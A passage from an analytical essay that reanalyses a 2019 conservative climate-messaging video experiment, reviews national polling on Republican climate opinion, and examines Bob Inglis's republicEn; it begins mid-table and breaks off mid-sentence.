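| Democrats: warming is real | 87% | 93% | +6 | ±5.7 |
| Democrats: humans cause it | 76% | 85% | +9 | ±7.5 |

For Republicans the calculation uses 270 people in each group, with p₁ and p₂ as the two percentages written as fractions:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/270 + p₂(1 − p₂)/270]

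By this measure, the 7-point gain in belief that warming is real could be chance, since the plausible range runs from a 1-point loss to a 15-point gain. The 16-point gain on future generations is about four standard errors from zero, and sampling error alone would very rarely produce a gain that large.

These margins are too narrow, though, because people in the same zip code tend to resemble each other. Twenty Republicans from one suburb provide less information than twenty from across the district. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where m is the number of respondents per zip code and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between zip codes rather than within them. Suppose the two districts had 50 zip codes, with about 11 Republican respondents in each, and that ρ was 0.05. The three Republican margins would then grow to about 10, 9 and 10 points,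 and the result on human causes would be only slightly larger than its margin.

Another problem is that the zip codes with the videos may have been more worried about the climate to begin with. The survey from before the campaign can help, because an analyst can subtract any earlier gap from the later one. But the earlier gap is also an estimate from a sample. If that sample had as many Republicans as the second, the subtraction would make the simple margins of error about 1.4 times as wide, and only the result on future generations would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

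Adjusting for respondents' other characteristics in a regression can recover some precision. In a similar experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, cut their standard error by more than half by adjusting for past election results, which predict a precinct's next vote very well. Nothing predicts an individual's answer about climate change that well. Party comes closest, but a comparison among Republicans already accounts for it. Adjusting for age, sex or education would probably narrow the margins of error only a little.

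Etter-Krause also lists gains among Republicans of 11 points in the importance they gave to global warming, 13 in worry about it and 12 in the harm they expected for themselves. All six outcomes moved in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same people answered all six questions. If the sample from the zip codes with the videos happened to include a few more moderate Republicans, all six answers would have risen together.

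### Who moved

On the two questions where we can compare the parties, Democrats gained 6 and 9 points and Republicans gained 7 and 10. Goldberg and colleagues concluded that Republicans drove the overall results, and Democrats did have less room to rise. Still, if the videos worked simply because conservatives trust messengers from their own side, they shouldn't have done almost as well with Democrats, whom the campaign wasn't trying to reach.

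The scientific content may have persuaded people regardless of who delivered it, or Democrats may also give extra weight to a Republican who speaks against his apparent interest. It is also possible that residents of the zip codes with the videos happened to be slightly more pro-environment already, which would raise the numbers for both parties whether or not the videos had any effect.

An independent reanalysis makes that possibility harder to dismiss. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the experiment's 7-point gain among Republicans, then compared ethnic groups across all parties. In the zip codes with the videos, white respondents were 0.8 points less likely to say that warming was happening (standard error 2.7 points), while Black respondents were 22 points more likely and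 respondents in the "other" category 26 points more likely.

An Air Force general and a former Republican congressman seem unlikely to have moved Black respondents by 22 points and white respondents not at all. In the zip codes without videos, only about 58 percent of Black respondents said that warming was happening, compared with 64 percent of white respondents. An unusually sceptical comparison group could explain much of the apparent gain. These results don't refute the result for Republicans, because white Republicans could have moved towards belief while other white respondents moved away. But they suggest that chance differences between the samples were large enough to affect the results.

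Harinen and colleagues conclude instead that the campaign backfired among white, middle-aged people. Their model picked out a tenth of the sample in which the videos seemed to lower belief by 45 points and another tenth in which they seemed to raise it by 64. Those figures are almost certainly inflated. To test the model, the researchers drew 1,600 people from the data with replacement, so the same person could appear several times, and only then split them into training and test sets. On average, about 55 percent of the test cases would have had a copy in the training data, which would make the model's predictions look more accurate than they were.

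Their ordinary regression is more trustworthy and shows much smaller effects. It estimates an effect of about −6 points for people aged 45 to 54 and −8 for people aged 55 to 64. By a rough calculation from their standard errors, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Targeting, funding and what nobody measured

Goldberg told Grist that persuasion works best on people in the middle, because trying to sway people firmly on either side is of little use or too difficult. Targeting the middle makes sense for advertising, but it limits what we can learn from the results about Republicans in general. Etter-Krause says that the company used its voter-file segments for both the polling and the videos, so the Republicans surveyed were probably more persuadable than average. They also lived in mixed suburbs. In a safely Republican rural district, a viewer might hear much more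 from neighbours who disagree with General Keys.

The researchers had also helped develop the videos, so they weren't disinterested evaluators. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* lists the funders as the Heising-Simons Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Fenton Communications, a public relations firm that was also part of the team testing the videos. A separate opinion-research firm, Wick, designed and conducted the polling, and outsiders were able to reanalyse the data, so there is no particular reason to suspect the numbers. But assessing a campaign involves many small choices, and having helped make it could affect them, so a group with no stake in the result should try to replicate it.

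The MacArthur money could also give the eco-right's conservative critics something to use against a larger campaign.

The experiment didn't measure how long the effects lasted. Goldberg said in *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis* (Jacobo, 2021) that it is hard to change people's minds for long with advertisements they scroll past in a newsfeed. SciComm Bites' *Americans Want Climate Policy* describes a 2024 study in which Benjamin Lyons and Ariel Hasell told Republicans how many of their fellow Republicans supported climate policies, and the participants' own support rose only briefly.

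The experiment also didn't measure votes, which are what a congressman notices, and the six reported outcomes don't include support for any policy. Coppock and colleagues' experiment suggests that votes are much harder to change. In the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, they randomly assigned 210 zip codes in Florida to receive Democratic advertisements about gun control or none. People watched at least three seconds of these advertisements more than 1.1 million times. The estimated effect on the Democratic share of the vote was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85. Combining this with three earlier field experiments gave an average effect of about 0.7 points. Those were partisan messages in the middle of an election, when voters were hearing from both sides, so the comparison with the climate videos is loose.

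### Later tests

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the New Climate Voices experiment in other districts. The closest test since then is in *Not Getting the Message on Climate?* (Carnes and Henderson, 2025), which analysed a large direct-mail campaign by an established non-profit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change. The campaign's postcards carried messages that had worked in earlier survey experiments, but they didn't change key climate attitudes.

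Carnes and Henderson then showed the same postcards to people in a survey. The cards changed attitudes, but only when participants had to pay attention to them. They also mailed cards with a scratch-off panel to catch the eye, but these did no better than plain ones. Videos may hold attention better than postcards, and seven videos should do more than a single card. Even so, the video campaign seemed to work far better than the postcards, though both were based on much the same idea.

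The only newer field test seems to be *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), in which research assistants talked briefly about climate change with 158 people on their doorsteps. It tested messages about scientific consensus and didn't use conservative speakers.

In *Insights from 76 Climate Persuasion Tests*, Rolfe-Redding, Rode and Benedict found that the messages in 76 American experiments changed the minds of, on average, about 2.3 percent of the people who saw them. The gains among Republicans in 2019 were three to seven times as large. Most of the 76 experiments showed people a message only once, often as text, so seven videos might well have a larger effect than average. Rolfe-Redding and colleagues also found that the messages changed beliefs more easily than support for policies.

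Coppock and colleagues combined the studies of advertising and votes by weighting each one by the inverse square of its standard error, and we can do something similar here. Suppose that, before seeing the 2019 results, we expected an effect of 2.3 points with a standard deviation of 3. Using the wider margins that allow for clustering, our best estimate would then be that the campaign raised belief that warming is real by about 3.5 points and belief that it will harm future generations by about 6 points. The standard deviation of 3 is a guess, and someone with more faith in repeated videos would choose a larger one and get higher estimates.

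### What a national campaign might do

Even if we take the reported effects at face value, a national campaign might not show up in the polls. The following example rests on assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that a national campaign reaches 10 percent of Republicans, moves them by 10 points and keeps half of that effect. The change among Republicans as a whole is

0.10 × 10 points × 0.5 = 0.5 points

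No ordinary poll could detect this. A survey of 1,000 adults might include 350 Republicans, and the change between two such surveys would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing the margin to half a point would require more than 70,000 Republicans in each survey.

The cost of advertising may not be the main obstacle. Coppock and colleagues' advertisements cost about 5 cents for each view of three seconds or more. At that price, showing seven such advertisements to a tenth of the roughly 77 million people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 would cost about $3 million. But three seconds is barely enough time to recognise a general and too short to hear his argument, and the campaign would have to pay again whenever the effect wore off.

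If the gain were 3.5 points instead of 10, the national change would be less than 0.2 points. National polls could therefore stay flat even if the videos changed the views of the people who saw them, and a campaign of this size would be too small to explain a rise of several points among Republicans.

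## Republican opinion in national polls

National polls show no such rise. In 2016, 20 percent of Republicans said that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. In 2026, after republicEn and the other two groups had been working for most of a decade, 21 percent said so. Over roughly the same years, Republicans became less worried about the climate and no more inclined to vote on it. They support a surprising number of climate policies when a pollster describes them, but much of that support looks shallow.

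### Where the parties started

In the autumn of 1997, Republicans and Democrats barely disagreed about whether global warming was happening. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports surveys of Americans taken just before and just after President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty, an international agreement to cut emissions. In the first survey, 73 percent of strong Democrats and 68 percent of strong Republicans said that warming was happening. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, the researchers' shorter account in *Resources*, puts the sample at 688 adults. If about 100 of them belonged to each group, the margin of error on the gap would be about 13 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

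Krosnick and colleagues also warned that national opinion can look stable while opinion within different groups changes a lot. That has since happened. In March 2026, worry about climate change was close to its record high among all Americans and at its record low among Republicans.

The parties had already split on the environment by the time Inglis launched his group in 2012. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared the environment with nearly a dozen other subjects in Gallup's polls, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration, and found that it divided Americans by party more than any of them. People split by party on global warming only as they learned about the issue and became familiar with elite cues, much as Zaller's model predicts.

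### Belief about the cause

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) contains the longest polling series on what causes warming. The share of Republicans who attributed rising temperatures to pollution from human activities fell from 52 percent in 2001 to 28 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats who did so rose from 72 to 90 percent.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has a shorter series with more detailed answers. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report how Republicans, including independents who lean towards the party, have explained warming since 2016:

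| Republicans' answer (%) | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human activity | 20 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 19 | 21 |
| Mostly natural patterns | 43 | 33 | 39 | 22 | 42 | 43 | 37 |
| No solid evidence of warming | 23 | 22 | 25 | 37 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| Not sure | 14 | 23 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 19 |

Pew's figure for human activity is lower than Gallup's partly because Pew's respondents can also say they aren't sure or there is no solid evidence. Almost everyone in Gallup's poll chose either human activity or natural causes. Gallup's figure fell by 24 points between 2001 and 2026, but Pew's has barely changed since 2016, which suggests that most of the fall in Republican belief happened before 2016.

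The margin of error for a change between two Pew surveys is about 3 points at these levels, so belief in human causes may have risen by 3 or 4 points over the decade without our being able to tell. But all seven readings are between 19 and 24 percent, so any undetected trend is probably small.

The row for "no solid evidence" is more surprising. Among Republicans nationally, 23 percent said there was no solid evidence of warming in both 2016 and 2026, although Republican politicians had reportedly dropped outright denial during these years and Axios credited the eco-right with a large part in that. The share rose to 37 percent in 2019, while the share citing natural patterns nearly halved, but both changes had reversed by 2022. These swings may have had more to do with how the 2019 survey asked the question than with people changing their minds.

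About a fifth of Republicans blame human activity at every level of education, so lack of schooling doesn't explain their doubt either. But more educated Republicans do seem more settled in their doubts. Among those with a postgraduate degree, 48 percent cite natural patterns and 10 percent aren't sure, compared with 29 and 26 percent among those who didn't go beyond high school. A speaker who explains the science to well-educated Republicans is probably talking to people who already have another explanation.

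### Worry and votes

Gallup's polling on worry is bleaker. The share of Republicans who worried "a great deal" about climate change averaged 15 percent between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 11 percent since. In March 2026 it was 6 percent, a record low. A single reading is noisy (if the sample included 300 Republicans, the margin of error would be almost 3 points), but the long-term averages fell too. 12 percent of Republicans expected warming to threaten their way of life, and 36 percent said its effects would never happen.

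Responses to one question in the same poll moved the other way. The share of Republicans who think the news exaggerates global warming fell from 78 to 71 percent in a year, and the share who think the news underestimates it rose from 6 to 14 percent. This may reflect a drop in climate coverage rather than a change in Republicans' views on climate, since the question is about the news. In the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind: Beliefs & Attitudes* (2026), 39 percent of Americans said they heard about global warming in the media at least once a month, down from a peak of 57 percent a few years earlier.

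Global warming was a low priority for Republican voters when the groups were young, and its importance to them has since fallen slightly. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, the share who call it "very important" to their vote has dropped since 2014 from 18 to 15 percent among liberal and moderate Republicans and from 8 to 4 percent among conservative ones. The latest figures come from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), a survey of 990 registered voters that November. Among all Republicans surveyed, 8 percent called global warming very important to their vote, and fewer than 1 percent chose it as their most important issue.

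Republicans sound more engaged in their answers to two differently worded questions, though neither was about how people vote. In the University of Chicago's *Americans' Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change*, 28 percent of Republicans called climate policy very important, while 65 percent said the same of immigration. According to *Climate Change in the American Mind: Data, Tools, and Trends*, an earlier Pew series found that the share of Republicans who wanted climate change to be a top government priority rose by 7 points between 2010 and 2018, compared with 27 points for Democrats.

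The party's two wings also differ a great deal. The table gives results for registered voters surveyed in April 2026, from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind: Politics and Policy* (2026).

| April 2026 (%) | Liberal and moderate Republicans | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress | 36 | 11 |
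| Clean energy should be a high or very high priority | 46 | 22 |
| Prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming | 40 | 18 |
| Candidate's support for action doesn't matter either way | 48 | 45 |
| Want to hear about it from candidates more often | 19 | 11 |
| Want to hear about it from candidates less often | 27 | 50 |

The sample contained 274 conservative Republicans and only 123 liberal and moderate ones, who were friendlier to climate action. Among conservatives, 36 percent preferred a candidate who opposes action, twice the share who preferred a supporter. If we combine the two groups in proportion to their numbers in the sample, about 25 percent of Republicans preferred a supporter, almost as many as the 29 percent who preferred an opponent, and nearly half didn't mind. But in a primary where conservatives turn out in larger numbers, a candidate who took up the issue could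 expect to lose more votes than he gained.

The small samples also make it easy to see trends that aren't there. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the share of liberal and moderate Republicans who called global warming a high priority rose from 25 to 36 percent. The two surveys included only 137 and 123 of these Republicans, so the margin of error on that 11-point change is about 12 points.

Republicans who agree with the eco-right rarely tell anyone in government. In the April survey, 2 percent of conservative Republicans and 1 percent of liberal and moderate ones had contacted officials in the past year to urge action on warming. That is a problem for Inglis in particular, because his approach depends on persuaded voters pressing their representatives.

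### Support for policies, and the Foreign Pollution Fee Act

Republicans support far more climate policy than their stated worry about climate change would suggest. In April 2026, 56 percent of conservative Republicans supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, although only 11 percent thought global warming should be a high priority. Just over half supported more funding for renewable energy research, and 85 percent supported paying farmers to store more carbon in the soil. A smaller share, 31 percent, supported moving the whole economy to clean energy by 2050.

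Some of these opinions are probably weakly held. Five months earlier, 45 percent of conservative Republicans had supported regulating carbon dioxide. The 11-point rise is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 points, and it is hard to think of anything the eco-right did that winter to cause it.

Republicans show less appetite for action when asked a broader question. Kennedy and Pula report that 31 percent of Republicans in 2026 say the federal government does too little to reduce the effects of climate change, compared with 35 percent in 2018 and 29 percent in 2023. By 2026 the Trump administration had left international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions, so the government was doing much less than in 2023. If Republicans had wanted the same amount of climate policy throughout, we would expect many more of them to say in 2026 that the government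 was doing too little. The share rose by only 2 points, which suggests that most Republicans were comfortable with the cuts or hadn't noticed them.

Polling on the Foreign Pollution Fee Act is the best evidence for the eco-right's belief that Republicans would accept the right climate policy. Republican senators proposed the bill, which would create a border carbon adjustment (a carbon charge on imports) without a carbon tax at home. In the November 2025 survey, 78 percent of registered voters supported it after reading a short description, including 83 percent of liberal and moderate Republicans and 69 percent of conservative ones. Only 2 percent of voters had heard even a moderate amount about it.

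The figure for conservatives is 24 points higher than their support for regulating carbon dioxide in the same survey. Solution aversion would predict this, since a fee on foreign steel doesn't look like regulation of Americans. But the survey's report also introduces the bill as a Republican proposal that would affect major polluters like China and help American companies compete. If respondents read something similar, they got a party cue, a foreign rival and a promise to domestic industry all at once. We can't tell which of these mattered, and some respondents may have liked the bill purely as trade policy.

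The description also included no argument against the bill. Importers would pass on some of the fee, and a critic would call it a tax on imported goods. Two-thirds of the supporters backed the bill only "somewhat", and people who have just heard of an idea have little reason to keep supporting it when their own side attacks it. A senator also can't expect much reward for backing the bill from constituents who have never heard of it. The 78 percent is better read as the share of voters who are open to the bill than as the share who want it.

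Most Democrats also supported the Republican bill, including 87 percent of liberal Democrats and 83 percent of other Democrats. Its association with Republicans doesn't seem to have reduced their support much, perhaps because they already wanted something like it.

### Younger Republicans

Age divides Republicans more than education does. Kennedy and Pula found that 39 percent of Republicans under 30 think human activity is the main cause of warming. The share falls to 24 percent among those 30 to 49, 15 percent among those 50 to 64, and 8 percent among those 65 and older. Among Democrats, it is 73 to 78 percent in every age group. Nearly half of Republicans under 30 say the federal government does too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of Republicans 50 and older.

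The American Conservation Coalition recruits from this younger group, and the numbers help explain its growth. The age differences don't show that the coalition changed anyone's mind, because Pew found similar ones in earlier surveys. Worried Republicans also differ from the rest in ideology. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *Which Republicans are worried about global warming?* found that 53 percent of alarmed or concerned Republicans called themselves moderates, compared with 26 percent of other Republicans.

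If today's young Republicans keep their views on climate, the party will change as they replace older members. But they might grow more sceptical with age, as they pay more taxes, follow politics more closely and hear more from party leaders. Or those who care most about climate might leave the party, so that the Republicans who remain at 50 are those who never cared about it.

The past decade allows a rough check. Suppose that one in eight of the Republicans in the 2026 survey had been too young for the 2016 one, and that they took the place of people with the views of today's over-65s. If nobody else changed, the share who blame human activity should have risen by

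(1/8) × (39 − 8) ≈ 4 points

The actual rise was 1 point, give or take about 3. Replacement may have been working slowly, but it seems more likely that something offset part of its effect. The one-in-eight figure is a guess, and the oldest Republicans of 2016 may have been less sceptical than those of 2026, which would make the expected rise smaller. A better test would follow the same people from their twenties into their forties. Until someone does that, it's risky to assume that younger Republicans will shift the party's opinion where persuasion hasn't.

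### Trump's influence

Donald Trump has dominated the Republican Party for most of the time the eco-right has been active, and he has consistently played down or denied global warming. If elite cues matter as much as Zaller thought, Trump should have undone much of the groups' work.

There is fairly good evidence that conservatives follow their leaders on climate. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which scientists agree and many conservatives don't. Conservatives who took in more news were more sceptical about climate change, but news had no influence on their views about evolution. If a general distrust of science or strong religious belief were behind both kinds of doubt, we would expect the same pattern for both. Tesler concluded that conservatives doubt global warming in large part because of what political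 elites say about it.

It is harder to say how much Trump himself added. *Trumpism, climate and COVID* found that people who approve of him are less likely to accept that human activities are changing the climate. He may have persuaded them, or people who already had doubts may have liked him for sharing them. His supporters seem unusually ready to follow him. They echoed his reversals on COVID-19 vaccines and on the Centers for Disease Control. In a CBS News poll of August 2023, 71 percent of them felt that what he told them was true, more than trusted their friends and family, conservative media or religious leaders. The most revealing test would be a similar reversal on climate, which he hasn't made.

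In the November 2025 survey, 47 percent of conservative Republicans supported American participation in the Paris climate agreement, but only 25 percent opposed Trump's decision to withdraw from it. At least 22 percent therefore favoured taking part but didn't oppose the withdrawal. Liberal and moderate Republicans showed a similar gap, with 79 percent in favour of taking part and 53 percent against withdrawing. Apparently, many Republicans who support a climate policy don't object when their own president abandons it.

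Opinion during Trump's first term fits this account less well. Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe in climate change* reported Monmouth University polls in which the share of Republicans who believed in climate change rose from 49 percent in 2015 to 64 percent after he took office. It also cited Yale data showing that Republicans' worry about climate change reached a record high in his first seven months. But Monmouth asked whether climate change is real, which is easier to accept than human responsibility for it, and Pew's figures on belief in human causes hardly changed in those years.

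Weather may explain some of the rise. Gallup found that national worry about warming rose by at least 5 points in each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, including 2016 and 2017. Whatever the cause, the increase means Trump's arrival didn't immediately turn Republicans against the issue.

Democrats may have reacted to Trump more strongly than Republicans did. Grist has pointed out that a president's critics may reject the beliefs he expresses, just as his supporters may adopt them. The share of Democrats who worry a great deal about climate change has averaged 69 percent since 2017, up from 49 percent in the previous eight years, while the Republican average fell by 4 points. These before-and-after comparisons can't show that Trump caused the shifts, because much else changed in 2017.

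*Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025), in the *International Political Science Review*, more directly examines Trump's effect on Republicans' scepticism. *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?* describes two experiments that exposed people to his false claims about climate, with and without a fact-check. It also cites earlier work suggesting that presidents have much less power over public attitudes than most people imagine. Even so, the president can be a problem for the eco-right without changing many minds, if he keeps Republicans from treating climate action as something their party wants.

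### What flat trends can and can't rule out

The eco-right has a reasonable reply to all this, which is that opinion might have fallen further without it. What the polls measure is

change in opinion = effect of the groups + effect of everything else

and only the total is visible. If everything else cost 5 points and the groups won 5 back, the line would be flat and the groups would have done very well. The groups' work had no comparison group, and Democrats can't serve as one, because they were responding to different leaders.

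The groups are unlikely to have canceled out a loss of several points, because they would have had to persuade millions of Republicans, and keep them persuaded, on small budgets. But these polls could easily have missed an effect of half a point, about what a national advertising campaign might achieve.

The share of Republicans who hold a view can also change because people join or leave the party. If 20 of 100 Republicans think humans cause warming and 5 of those 20 leave, the share drops from 20 percent to about 16 percent (15 of 95) without anyone changing their mind. Many moderates left the party in the 2010s and 2020s and many new voters joined, mostly for reasons unrelated to climate. A moderate Republican persuaded by a conservative speaker in 2014 would have been a real convert, but if she called herself an independent by 2018, Gallup would no longer have counted her as a Republican.

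## Bob Inglis and republicEn

Bob Inglis is a Republican whose change of mind on climate is well documented, mostly in his own accounts. He describes it in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bridging the Partisan Climate Divide*, a public conversation with the climatologist Michael Mann in February 2025. During his first six years in Congress, from 1993, Inglis called climate change nonsense. All he knew about it was that Al Gore was for it, a clear out-group cue, and for a congressman from Greenville and Spartanburg, South Carolina, "that was the end of the inquiry".

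Inglis ran for the Senate in 1998, lost, and went back to practising real estate law. When he ran for his old House seat in 2004, his son, who had just turned 18, promised to vote for him but insisted that he do better on the environment. Inglis's wife and four daughters took the son's side. Inglis then visited Antarctica with the House Science Committee and saw the evidence of climate change in the ice cores. On another committee trip, to the Great Barrier Reef, he went snorkelling with an Australian climate scientist, Scott Heron, and became convinced that Heron, like him, saw God's work in the reef.

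This account supports the idea that people listen to those they identify with, but the identity that mattered was religious. Heron was a scientist and a fellow believer, and Inglis doesn't mention his politics. Inglis's change of mind also took years, pressure from his whole family and two expeditions that few voters will make, which together are much more persuasive than a 20-minute talk to a Rotary club.

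### The 2009 bill

Inglis voted against the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill in 2009. He told The Washington Times (2015) that the bill was an enormous tax increase that would have decimated American manufacturing. But he also said that "if you're going to oppose, you need to propose". His alternative was the Raise Wages, Cut Carbon Act, which would have taxed carbon emissions and cut the payroll tax, the tax on wages that funds Social Security.

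We can get a rough idea of how such a swap works from the $30 a ton that Inglis now uses as an example. Americans emit a little under 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year from energy, so the tax would raise about $144 billion. The payroll tax takes 12.4 percent of roughly $10 trillion in wages, half from the worker and half from the employer. The new revenue would therefore pay for a cut of

$144 billion / $10 trillion ≈ 1.4 percentage points

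A worker earning $30,000 would gain about $420 a year if her employer passed on its half. Inglis says the tax would add 30 cents to a gallon of gasoline and $11 to the average family's electricity bill. If she buys 500 gallons a year and the $11 is monthly, she would pay $282 more for gasoline and electricity, and higher prices for other goods would take some of the remaining $138 or so. Citing the Congressional Budget Office, Inglis says the bottom 70 percent of Americans would come out ahead.

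Retirees, who vote heavily in Republican primaries, would gain nothing from a payroll tax cut, though Social Security's inflation adjustment would cover some of their higher costs. But probably few primary voters worked this out. Inglis himself advises against doing what he did, introducing a carbon tax during the Great Recession while representing "perhaps the reddest district of the reddest state".

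### Why he lost

In June 2010 Inglis, who had held the seat for 12 years in all, finished second of five candidates in the Republican primary, with a little over a quarter of the vote. In the runoff two weeks later, his share rose only to 29 percent, even though three other challengers had been eliminated. Trey Gowdy, a prosecutor with Tea Party support, won with 71 percent.

Inglis had a conservative voting record, with a lifetime rating of 93.5 percent from the American Conservative Union, which scores members of Congress on their votes. But he had voted for the 2008 bank rescue and against President George W. Bush's troop surge in Iraq. He calls climate his "main heresy", and The Spokesman-Review's *Former South Carolina Rep. brings ‘conservative solution to climate change’ to Spokane* reports that he now lists all three among his reasons for losing.

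Two other Republicans help to separate these causes. Gresham Barrett, a congressman from the neighbouring district, had also voted for the bank rescue but had not proposed a carbon tax. On the day Inglis lost his runoff, Barrett lost the Republican runoff for governor to Nikki Haley with 35 percent, only 6 points more than Inglis. Haley was an unusually strong candidate and the whole state was voting, so the 6-point gap doesn't measure how much support Inglis lost over the carbon tax. But Barrett's result does suggest that a sitting South Carolina congressman could lose badly that year without having proposed a carbon tax.

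Jeff Flake of Arizona, the Republican co-sponsor of Inglis's bill, is the more revealing case. Flake had voted against the bank rescue. He won his primary easily in the summer of 2010 and was elected to the Senate two years later. A co-sponsor attracts less attention than the main sponsor, and Arizona and South Carolina are different states. Still, if backing a carbon tax had been enough to end a conservative's career in 2010, Flake should have been in serious trouble. Most likely, climate lost Inglis a good many votes, but he would probably have had a hard primary anyway.

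### What republicEn does

Inglis turned to climate advocacy full-time in 2011, according to Citizens’ Climate Radio's *The Tide Is Rising*. republicEn, which began as the Energy and Enterprise Initiative, is still a project of George Mason University's climate communication centre. The "En" stands for energy, entrepreneurship and the environment.

Inglis told the magazine OZY, in *Can He Persuade the GOP to Fight Climate Change?* (2016), that he needed 200 right-leaning activists in each of 25 Republican House districts, or 5,000 people, to press his former colleagues into voting on carbon pricing. republicEn listed just over 1,000 members at the time. By February 2025 it had about 10,000, twice the target, but the House still hadn't voted on a carbon price.

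Part of the explanation may be where the members live. If 10,000 members were spread evenly over all 435 districts, each district would have about 23, far fewer than 200. Some members may also have done no more than sign up online. Inglis told the audience at the Kleinman Center that the membership needed "a couple of zeros on the end", which would bring it to a million, and that the budget probably did too.

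The group's monthly reports describe its activities in detail but not its spending. They name a few staff, including Chelsea Henderson, who runs editorial content, Wen Lee, who manages local outreach liaisons, and Angela Larck, who produces webinars. In 2025 republicEn named Indiana, Florida and Georgia as target states and young conservatives as a target audience. It publishes opinion pieces in regional newspapers, and its podcast finished its twelfth season in June 2026.

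Inglis's talks are still the centre of the work. In September 2026 republicEn expected to reach 100 events by the end of the month, a record pace. Some were for Republican clubs and College Republicans, and others for Rotary clubs, churches and universities. The largest audience it mentioned was 150 people at a university symposium. If every event had drawn that many, the total would have been 15,000 people, or about one for every 5,000 Trump voters in 2024. A speaker can't change national opinion at that rate unless his listeners pass the message on or are influential themselves.

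The group does try to reach influential people. Its September report lists seven officials and political figures whom Inglis met that month, including four mayors, a Georgia state senator and a district chairman of the Indiana Republican Party, but no member of Congress. In July, republicEn published an endorsement from Don Weaver, a Republican on the Richland County Council in South Carolina, who said Inglis "may be onto something" and that "maybe we should consider" the tax swap. Though cautious, the endorsement is a real gain, since Weaver is a former president of the state taxpayers' association.

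Otherwise the reports mostly count events, opinion pieces and press mentions. Early in 2025, republicEn (2025) reported that an advertisement featuring Inglis had reached more than 2.5 million people on X and drawn over 119,000 engagements, or about one for every 21 people reached. An engagement on X can be a hostile reply. None of these figures measures how many people changed their minds.

In August 2026 Inglis asked a Republican club in Columbia whether he should begin his talks with the story of his conversion or with competition from China. They shouted "China!", and he has led with China since. He gives 100 talks a year, so he could test the two openings fairly easily by tossing a coin before each talk and having listeners fill in an anonymous card afterwards. He would learn more about which opening works from a year of this than from one room of political operatives, and he could use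 a follow-up email to check whether the effect lasted.

The conversion story depends on Inglis telling it, but any Republican can use the new opening about Chinese electric cars. If audiences respond better to that opening, the message may matter more than the messenger. The new opening also leads less directly to his remedy, since someone worried about Chinese carmakers could just as well ask for tariffs or subsidies.

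### The cost of being a convert

Losing office for a belief is good evidence of sincerity, and Inglis won praise for it from outside his party. The John F. Kennedy Library Foundation gave him its Profile in Courage Award in 2015. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who co-wrote a carbon-pricing bill, tweeted that Inglis was his new American hero. This praise fits the geoengineering survey in which Democrats trusted a Republican speaker more than Republicans did.

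The same praise can hurt him among conservatives. Inglis once dismissed climate change because Gore was for it. He now tells audiences that Gore has supported essentially Inglis's plan for about 30 years, and offers this as a sign that the country could come together. A Republican who reasons as Inglis did in the 1990s would see it as a reason to stop listening.

The Washington Times reports that hecklers often interrupted Inglis's talks to Republican and libertarian audiences, and that a documentary shows a room slowly emptying as he speaks. The broadcaster Glenn Beck attacked him on Fox News. Inglis said that his old allies avoided being photographed with him and that "you sort of lose your tribe".

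His defeat also shows a retired voter that Inglis means what he says, but a state legislator with a primary next year may mainly take it as a warning against doing the same. Inglis's plan needs both of them. Each time someone says he lost his seat over climate, they repeat that warning, and they make the danger sound simpler than it was by leaving out the bank rescue. This may be the best argument for opening with China when speaking to officeholders.

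The evidence of Inglis's sincerity also weakens with time. His position on climate change contributed to his defeat in 2010, but he has since made a career of advocating it. That doesn't make him less sincere, but a suspicious listener can now say he holds the position because it is his job, an explanation that wasn't available when he was in Congress.

### Republicans who kept their seats

John Curtis of Utah shows that talking about climate doesn't have to end a Republican's career. He entered the House in 2017 from one of the most Republican districts in the country and founded the House's Conservative Climate Caucus in 2021. In 2024 he ran for Mitt Romney's Senate seat. Trump endorsed Trent Staggs, but Curtis won nearly half the vote in a four-way primary, well ahead of Staggs, and then won the general election comfortably.

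The most obvious difference between the two men is the remedy each proposes. Curtis talks about cutting emissions through innovation and says fossil fuels can be part of the answer. He hasn't made a new tax his cause. If solution aversion is at work, we would expect Republican voters to tolerate his approach much more easily than the tax Inglis proposed.

But Curtis also ran 14 years later, when the anger over the bank rescue had passed. Utah Republicans have been cooler towards Trump than Republicans in most states, and they had already elected Romney. So his win shows that a Republican well known for caring about climate can win a primary in a very conservative state, but not that he could have won had he backed Inglis's bill.

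Other cases point the same way:

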